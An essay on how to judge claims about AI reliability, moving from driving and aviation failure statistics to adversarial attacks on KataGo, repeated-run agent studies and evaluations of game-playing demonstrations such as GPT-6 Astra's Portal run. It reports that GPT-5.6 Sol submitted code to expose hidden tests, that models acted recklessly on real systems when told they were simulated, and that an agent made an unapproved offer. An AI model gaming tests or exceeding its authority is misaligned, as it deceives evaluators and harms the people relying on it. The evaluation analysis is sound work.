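*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

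That is the best case, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they do cause some, estimating the death rate to within 20% requires driving far enough to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Larger fleets can finish sooner, but they have to cover the same distance.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. That record could only rule out death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles by the 3/n rule, or about 210 times the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates, provided the cars have no failures.

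Aviation asks for much more. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

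t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, a program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To establish the same chance for a billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the common faults early, and the remaining ones may each cause an error only once in thousands of years. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

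Engineers usually know more than a test record shows, however. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a writer made this point in December 2025 in reply to Kalra and Paddock. The writer argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. But the writer concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini similarly find that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours must essentially have believed that claim before the test.

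That belief needs its own evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with nearly identical products. Littlewood and Strigini find such evidence weak for complex software. A large neural network with billions of weights is a harder case, since its developers did not write the rules it follows. Finishing a video game adds very little evidence, because it is one successful test, in different conditions, of a system that nobody designed for the new job.

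Some safety-critical uses require less dependability. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where surgery by humans is quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. A hospital would still need to measure how both the robot and the surgeons perform to know whether the robot reduces that risk.

### What a game leaves out

Games let players recover from failure. The Minecraft team, for example, came back from all 605 of its deaths. Outside games, even sending an email can be impossible to undo. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a day. In one task, an agent at a television station offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one run, the agent later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

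Game-playing agents also often receive exact data, such as coordinates read from the game's memory, whereas real sensors can freeze, drift or get dirty. Aviation regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. To resemble such a test, a Pokémon harness would have to occasionally report the wrong square or stop reporting the player's health during a battle.

Everything that happens in a game comes from its program, so a player with enough practice can meet almost every kind of event. No program limits what can happen on a road, so even a driver with long practice can meet something new. An agent can also be wrong about whether its setting is simulated or real. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), models that had been told they were in a simulation acted recklessly on real systems.

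A game's score can also differ from what people want. If a game awards points only for shooting down the opponent, an agent has no reason to avoid manoeuvres that would endanger its own side in a real exercise. The best-known contest between an AI and a fighter pilot had this problem.

### From a simulated dogfight to an F-16

In August 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI pilots in a flight simulator. The winning agent, which Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. It won 5–0, according to the organisers' press release from Johns Hopkins APL. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

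Heron won all five fights, but its failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 45%. Its much longer record against the other AI pilots, 213 kills and 16 deaths, gives a better idea of its reliability. A pilot that loses 7% of its fights has about a 70% chance of winning five in a row, so winning all five does not show that Heron had become unbeatable. Banger may also have been easier or harder to beat than some of the programs.

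The agent knew the exact state of both aircraft at every moment. Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists this as one of several caveats, because it let the agent exploit its very precise control. A human pilot has to look for the opponent and judge its speed, and sometimes loses sight of it. Heron's agent also flew straight at Banger's aircraft. Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight* reports that human pilots pointed out this would break the rules of a training fight. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, gave a fair description of the result when he said the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario", as quoted in C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020).

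DARPA then took the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The agency announced in 2024 that AI agents had flown it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, progressing to practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

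The flights are strong evidence that skills learned in simulation can help fly a real fighter, but much weaker evidence that the software would be safe without a pilot on board. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 13% per flight. The software also kept changing, so the early flights tested a different system from the late ones.

### A racing drone

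Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, shows in more detail what simulation can leave out. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described it in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2023). Pilots in this sport steer small drones through a series of gates at high speed, using video from an onboard camera. Swift's network learned to race by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which could supply the drone's exact position, speed and orientation and the location of the next gate.

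A real drone has to estimate these. Swift used its camera and motion sensors, and its estimates were sometimes wrong, especially in fast flight. The air and the motors also behaved a little differently from the simulated ones. The researchers therefore flew the real drone, recorded how far its estimates and movements differed from the simulator's, added these differences to the simulator and trained the network further.

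Swift then raced three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time. It flew a physical drone using only onboard sensors. Simulation made this possible, because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts and a real drone would have been wrecked long before it learned to fly the course.

Swift's losses matter more for safety. Four of the ten followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. It therefore lost eight of 25 races, or 32%, through a collision. A racing drone can crash that often and still beat champions, because each crash loses only one race, but the same rate would be unacceptable for a drone that carries medicine over a town. The races took place on a purpose-built indoor course, where a crash endangered nobody. The researchers also noted that the perception system could fail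 if the surroundings looked different, for example under different lighting. Human pilots can also carry on after a crash that leaves the drone intact, which they noted Swift had not learned to do.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human on average. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a paper first released in 2022, introduced an attack that beat KataGo in 97% of games.

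The attacker is a network trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the response, but it had no access to the weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo apparently misjudges whether such a ring is in danger and doesn't rescue it in time. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid the trap. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

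Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already started using in December 2022, was to begin a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The table shows how often new attackers won. The last column gives the number of search steps KataGo could use for each move; about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

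| Version of KataGo | Defence | Attacker's wins | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Practice from attack positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 91%, with a new kind of attack | 512 |
| May 2024 | More of the same | 56% | 65,536 |
| Experimental | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
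| Experimental | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42%, with another attacker | 65,536 |

The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained against. A version trained on attack positions never lost to the original attacker. But new attackers soon found variants, most of which still used a ring of stones but changed its size or shape. Training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

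More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo could search 16 times as much.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. The new program played at a professional level but lost to the same trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, the training method all these programs share. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such rings.

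The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well the current one would defend itself. It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models, which learn in other ways. The results do show that a system with a high average can still have a failure that is easy to trigger. If KataGo won thousands of ordinary games in a row, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall below 0.1%, but only against opponents who play ordinary Go. The same limit applies to a driving system's excellent record if someone sticks misleading markings on a road sign. Where nobody is looking for weaknesses, the average is a better guide, though rare natural conditions can still expose them.

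### Repeated runs of today's agents

Since late 2025, researchers have increasingly run language-model agents on the same task several times, which lets them measure reliability directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service cases. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

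They calculated the consistency of the results on each task from the share p of successful runs:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A model that fails all five also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of the tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, while an agent that completes about half scores 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues find that small models are often as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because large models have more ways of solving a task. Another reason could be that the formula gives high scores for consistent failure.

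Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and the overall reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges seem to fit the conclusion but are hard to compare, because the reliability score includes measures on which even weak models do well, such as coping with failed tools, and so has little room to rise. The separate measures are more convincing evidence. Consistency across runs remained low, and in the research tasks models had not become clearly better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

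Rewording the instructions hurt most models' performance more than broken tools did. The most sensitive agent lost 24% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the request. A game harness would not reveal this weakness, because it sends an identical prompt thousands of times.

Two later studies tested newer models on office and business tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. A program then checked the company's records for missing, wrong or extra changes. Barres and colleagues ran each of their 100 office tasks three times.

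| Study | Model | Average success | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ko and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Barres and colleagues, 3 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on tasks completed every time. Qwen completed nearly nine in ten tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only about one in ten every time, so a company that judged it by its best attempts would overestimate how reliably it works.

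The table also shows how much the assumption of independence matters. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 0.03% of them 20 times out of 20. It completed nearly half that consistently, so there must be many tasks it almost always gets right and others it rarely gets right. A company can take advantage of this by testing the agent on the company's own tasks and giving it only those it completes reliably. Retries help less than the formula predicts for the same reason. With a 68.2% chance on every task, Astra would have solved 97% at least once in three runs, but it solved 84%.

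Other studies found similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, models solved one-third to one-half as many tasks in all three runs as they solved at least once. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which left some instructions ambiguous, two models each solved 49.0% of one group of tasks at least once, but one solved 31.3% every time and the other 25.5%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that task length also matters, with the average success of ten models falling from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones.

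These rates don't describe office work in general. Barres and colleagues, for instance, kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, which lowers the scores. They also had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays. The average agent matched the professionals on discretion, such as keeping a confidence or leaving a decision to the person responsible, and did better on everything else. So an unreliable agent may be no worse than the person it would replace.

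Still, the remaining failures matter when actions are irreversible. With more reasoning, the agents failed to do required things 30% less often, but did forbidden things only 10% less often. Across models, a broad index of capability also correlated only weakly with keeping confidences (0.30), compared with 0.87 for the rest of the checks. Players finish a long game mostly by doing the required things, and few games have a penalty for saying too much.

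An agent needs to be more reliable when no one checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews all its work, but it would be unacceptable on its own. Review only helps if the reviewer notices the failures, and many are hard to spot. Li, Ko and colleagues found that failed attempts often ended normally, after valid-looking changes to the records.

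Using a second model as the reviewer may not help much. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade the office runs without a list of what to check, four missed more than half the failures. Littlewood and Strigini described a related problem with backup software in 1993. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program catches fewer of the first one's errors than it would if their failures were independent.

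## How to judge a claim about a game-playing model

People may need different information from the same demonstration. A government tester may want to know whether the model could help with a cyberattack, while a company may want to know whether it can handle refunds. A researcher may want to know how much of the win came from the model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance on testing advanced AI, tells evaluators to start from their objectives and choose tests to match.

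### Danger, purchase and research

Suppose a model plays Lantern Maze 20 times in each of three harnesses. It opens the door twice when it receives only the current frame, 12 times when it can also keep notes, and 20 times when the harness includes a route-finder.

Someone who assesses a model for dangerous abilities needs the best result that any harness can produce, because people who want to misuse the model can write tools for it too. Even one success in 20 attempts may matter, since an attacker only has to get into a network once. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators who have several versions of a model or its harness to use the one that performs best (METR, 2024).

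A buyer needs the success rate in the harness that the company will deploy. If the product keeps notes but has no route-finder, that rate is 12 in 20, and the perfect score is irrelevant. The buyer also needs enough runs to put a useful bound on the failure rate. According to NIST, the US standards agency, automated benchmarks can inform purchasing decisions but can't meet every evaluation objective. They can miss reliability, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the agency with researchers' findings on how to measure it.

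A researcher who wants to measure the model's own contribution needs all three results, and the same three for other models. The headline "AI solves the maze every time" would be accurate, but it would mislead the buyer, and the researcher would learn almost nothing from it.

### How a weak harness hides ability

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. A test under-elicits a model when its conditions keep the model from using an ability it has. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes several ways to avoid this, such as using a harness that has the model repeatedly improve its answer, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. It warns that testers who skip this work may significantly underestimate both the model's abilities and what a skilled misuser could do with it.

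In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled after OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. With those two settings changed, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. It also produced about a sixth as much output across the public games. OpenAI sells the interface it recommends for such tests, but ARC Prize found the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, the harness that gave Astra the higher score also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

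A limit on computation can have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with the clearest gains in cybersecurity and software development. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a fixed budget also distorts comparisons over time. The institute notes that raising the budget changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

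A low score alone doesn't show whether the harness or the model is at fault. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which a developer could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Reading the logs helps to tell them apart. If a model finds the exit in Lantern Maze and forgets it ten moves later because the harness deleted the record, the failure is spurious. If the model is given the full map and still walks into the wall, better notes won't help. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* argues for reading transcripts this way, since a pass rate can't show whether more engineering would raise it.

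Helping a model perform at its best, known as elicitation, can go too far for some purposes. A model that keeps notes is still using what it found out itself, but a walkthrough gives it information it failed to find. Someone assessing dangerous abilities can ignore this difference if a person misusing the model could also provide a walkthrough, but a researcher studying what the model can find out by itself can't.

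### A procedure in ten steps

General skill here means the ability to figure out and play a game that nobody prepared the model or the harness for. Steps 1 to 5 come first because they need only answers and records from the developer. Steps 6 to 9 require new runs, and step 10 requires testing the model on the real job.

1. Identify the exact weights. Find out the model's version and reasoning setting, and whether either changed during the run. If the same weights also write software and answer questions, that counts for general skill. A separate version that exists only for this game counts against it.

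2. Ask about training on the game. The answer should cover pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and similar games as well as this one. A release date after the end of the training data counts in the model's favour, and practice on the same levels counts against it. If the developer won't answer, the question stays open, because the outward signs of fine-tuning can mislead.

3. List every input and every action. A model that sees what a human player sees and presses the same buttons must do the seeing, planning and steering itself. A guide and a menu of sensible moves, like Jev's, leave it much less to do. Compare the list with the log, since a model may find a trick that nobody intended. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In some cases the model had submitted code designed to reveal a task's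 hidden tests. Testers should decide before a run whether exploiting a bug in the game counts as winning.

4. Count human interventions and harness edits. One prompt at the start and unchanged code until the end count for the model. A hint at the place where earlier runs got stuck counts against it, and so does a tool that the developer wrote for that place, even if both came before the final recording.

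5. Ask for all runs, not the best. Eighteen wins in 20 attempts show that the system can repeat its success. One win in 50 could be luck.

6. Swap the model. Put a weaker model in the same harness, and then a program that chooses at random. If both fail, the win depended on something in the original model. If the random program also finishes, the harness or a forgiving game explains the win.

7. Strip the harness, one aid at a time. *TextQuests* (2025) compares models on the same text adventures with and without clues. Its harness also saves the game at every step and lets the agent return to any earlier point, which is another aid that a tester could remove. General skill becomes more likely if the model still wins without the guide, even slowly, and less likely if it gets nowhere. Failure after the removal of memory is weaker evidence, because the test may then under-elicit the model.

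8. Alter the game. Move the walls or change a rule, and use human players to check the difficulty. A model with general skill should notice the change and adapt. One that keeps following the old route probably learned the route.

9. Try a held-out game, in a general harness and with a sensible budget. A win at roughly the pace of first-time human players is the strongest support for general skill in this list. Repeated failure is substantial evidence against it, provided that the logs show no spurious cause.

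10. Test the real task. If a company wants a model to process refunds, success on its own past refund requests is better evidence than any game. Failure there refutes a claim about refunds, but the model may still be good at unfamiliar games.

Few people need all ten steps. A buyer who can run step 10 often enough can skip most of the others, because the buyer doesn't need to know whether the skill is general. An assessor of dangerous abilities should reverse step 7, adding aids until the result stops improving. Steps 6 to 9 matter most to researchers and to anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on an untested task.

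### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these results against each other. In its odds form, it is:

odds after = odds before × P(result | general skill) ÷ P(result | narrow explanation)

Narrow explanations include training on the game, a remembered walkthrough and a game-specific harness. The fraction compares how likely the result would be under each explanation. The numbers in this example are invented.

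Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model has general skill. A video then shows the model finishing a famous game. The observer thinks the model had an 80% chance of finishing if it has general skill and a 60% chance if a narrow explanation is true. The new odds are 1/4 × 0.8/0.6 = 1/3, or 1 to 3. The probability rises only to 25%, because a narrow system would probably have produced the video too.

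Now suppose the observer instead sees the model win an unseen game in a general harness. The probability of this win is 0.6 for a model with general skill and 0.03 for a narrow system. The new odds of general skill are 1/4 × 0.6/0.03 = 5, or 5 to 1, and the probability rises to 83%. A model with general skill is less likely to win this game than to win the famous one, but the win is far stronger evidence of general skill because a narrow system would hardly ever manage it.

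The same rule covers failures and selective reporting:

| Result (all numbers invented) | If general skill | If narrow | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a famous game | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Wins an unseen game in a general harness | 0.60 | 0.03 | 83% |
| Loses that unseen game | 0.40 | 0.97 | 9% |
| Loses it in a harness that erases its memory | 0.95 | 0.99 | 19% |
| Wins at least one of 20 unseen games, and the developer reports only that win | 1.00 | 0.46 | 35% |

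The fourth row is an example of under-elicitation. With its memory erased, even a skilled model nearly always loses, so a loss barely changes the observer's estimate. In the last row, the developer tried 20 games and published the one that went well. If the games are independent, a narrow system with a 3% chance of winning each game has a 46% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.97^20). A viewer who doesn't know about the other 19 games would put the probability that the model is skilled at 83% instead of 35%.

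Multiplying the odds again for each new result is correct only if the results are independent under each explanation. If a model trained on a famous game, the same training explains its wins in 20 videos of that game, and the later videos add almost no evidence. Multiplying by a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 for each video would wrongly raise the probability to about 99%.

The calculation with invented numbers also simplifies by assuming that only one explanation is true, while a real model may remember part of a game and work out the rest. It can still help decide which test to run next, since the best test is the one whose result would differ most between the explanations.

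### GPT-6 Astra's Portal run

Portal, released in 2007, is a puzzle game in which the player places two linked openings on walls, floors or ceilings and passes from one to the other. A player who falls into one opening can fly out of the other at speed, and many of the puzzles rely on this. In September 2026, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the game from beginning to end.

CozyBlaze connected Codex to a controller built on a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that pauses and resumes the game. Rocky (2026), in *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own*, describes the project's public notes. In each round, Astra received a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle. It then wrote a plan specifying how far to turn, how long to hold each key and when to jump or fire. The game ran the plan and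 paused again. One plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds.

GPT-6 Astra's run through *Portal* took almost 24 hours, but the game was moving for only 1 hour, 53 minutes and 37 seconds of that time, according to K.K. (2026) in *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略*. The game was paused for the other 92% or so. The video that most people watched leaves out the pauses and lasts about two hours. Astra made 3,336 tool calls, an average of one for every two seconds of play, so it seems to have checked its progress often and seldom used the longest plans.

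Tom's Hardware puts the cost at $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, though CozyBlaze's $200 monthly subscription covered it. Rocky gives the total as 434.8 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The system had already processed about 98% of them in an earlier call.

The table applies the ten steps to the run.

| Step | What the accounts of the run show | Result |
|---|---|---|
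| 1. Exact weights | GPT-6 Astra, a general model, at its highest reasoning setting; Fast mode after an interruption | Passes, apart from the change of mode |
| 2. Training on the game | Only OpenAI could say | Unknown |
| 3. Inputs and actions | No walkthrough or hints; web search, shell and browser off; exact position supplied and game paused | Passes in part |
| 4. Interventions and edits | A restart after the service ran short of capacity, and an instruction at the end to let the credits play | Passes for the run; earlier edits unknown |
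| 5. All runs | One success | Unknown |
| 6. Other models | No comparison | Unknown |
| 7. Stripped harness | No comparison | Unknown |
| 8. Altered game | No comparison | Unknown |
| 9. Held-out game | A famous game from 2007 | Fails |
| 10. Real task | Not part of the run | Needs separate tests |

Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* fails step 9 most clearly. It calls the game's world an unfamiliar environment, but players had been publishing solutions to Portal for 19 years. With web search turned off, Astra couldn't look up a solution, but it could still have reproduced one from its pretraining data.

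Memorized solutions can't account for everything Astra did. A written solution might tell the player to put one portal on the far wall and drop into the other from the ledge. Astra still had to find the wall in a small picture, turn the camera by the right angle and time the drop. Models have failed at Zork even with a complete guide in the prompt, and Portal requires much more precise movement. So the run is good evidence that Astra can turn pictures and coordinates into accurate movements and keep going through thousands of corrections. It is weaker evidence that Astra can invent solutions to such puzzles.

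The exact coordinates and the pauses made some of this work easier. The controller could also hold a key for precisely the planned time, which a human hand can't do. Codex helped with memory, because it keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. But Astra had the disadvantage of receiving single pictures, while a human player sees continuous movement. That may explain why K.K. saw it struggle at times with moving platforms.

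凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026) reports that the hobbyist, CozyBlaze, thinks many problems remain and that nobody should treat the run as a standardised benchmark. The run deserves far less weight than a win in an unseen game, but somewhat more than the video of a famous game in the Bayes example, because a system without a walkthrough or a menu is less likely to win for narrow reasons.

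Other people could settle several of the unknowns because CozyBlaze published the controller, settings and cleaned logs, with instructions for repeating the run on Windows. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the same controller would cover step 6, and removing the coordinates would cover part of step 7. Ten more runs with Astra would cost about $5,700 at list prices and give a first estimate of its success rate. CozyBlaze wants to try Portal 2 next, but that game is also old and famous. New, unpublished puzzle rooms would better test whether Astra can solve such puzzles without remembering them.

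Other tests have already produced results for step 10. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer, at about 40 minutes per task. On the freelance projects of the *Remote Labor Index*, Astra did acceptable work about 21% of the time. Someone estimating how well Astra does office work should start from those figures, and the Portal run would change the estimate very little.

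### A private dungeon

*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a smaller test from the summer of 2026 that avoided a weakness of the Portal run. The game was a new ten-room text adventure that a hobbyist had written in April, so no model could have read a walkthrough of it. The player needs three keys to get out. In the hardest puzzle, a crank turns a room other than the one it is in, and the player has to go and look to discover this.

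The hobbyist tried successive models on the game. Claude Fable 5 worked out the turning room in two of three trials but never escaped. Claude Opus 5 then finished the dungeon in 76 turns, while a perfect player would need 48. According to the log, it tested two wrong ideas about the crank before it noticed the open passage. The hobbyist also checked that no hints had leaked between parts of the system. The private game, the comparison with other models and the wrong guesses recorded in the log are all evidence of general skill.

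Step 4 is the problem because, although the dungeon was new to the model, the hobbyist had spent four months refining the harness on that dungeon alone. The harness made the model write down hypotheses before each move and keep a map of causes and effects, which is useful in many games but suits a puzzle about a distant crank especially well. The hobbyist also changed the harness the night before the winning run, so the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could come partly from that change.

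Running Fable 5 in the new harness and Opus 5 in the old one would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Testing a second dungeon with the same harness would show whether the success extends beyond the first. The hobbyist considered expanding the dungeon or randomising its paths, but was satisfied with the result and stopped. Being satisfied after one reported win seems premature, although the result is still better evidence of working out an unfamiliar game than Astra's much more spectacular one.

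### What to disclose

Developers can answer most of the questions in steps 1 to 5 cheaply, because a good harness already records what they need. Anyone who publishes a demonstration should state:

- the model's exact version and settings, and any change to them during the run
- what is known about its training on this game and on similar ones, including what the developer can't find out
- the full prompt and every input, especially data from the game's memory
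- every action open to the model, the code that carries it out, and whether the game pauses
- every human intervention, and every change to the harness since the first attempt
- the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and of deaths and reloads in the published run
- playing time, real time, cost and any cuts in the video
- results with other models or with fewer aids, or a statement that nobody has tried
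- the harness code and the complete log, or the reason for withholding them
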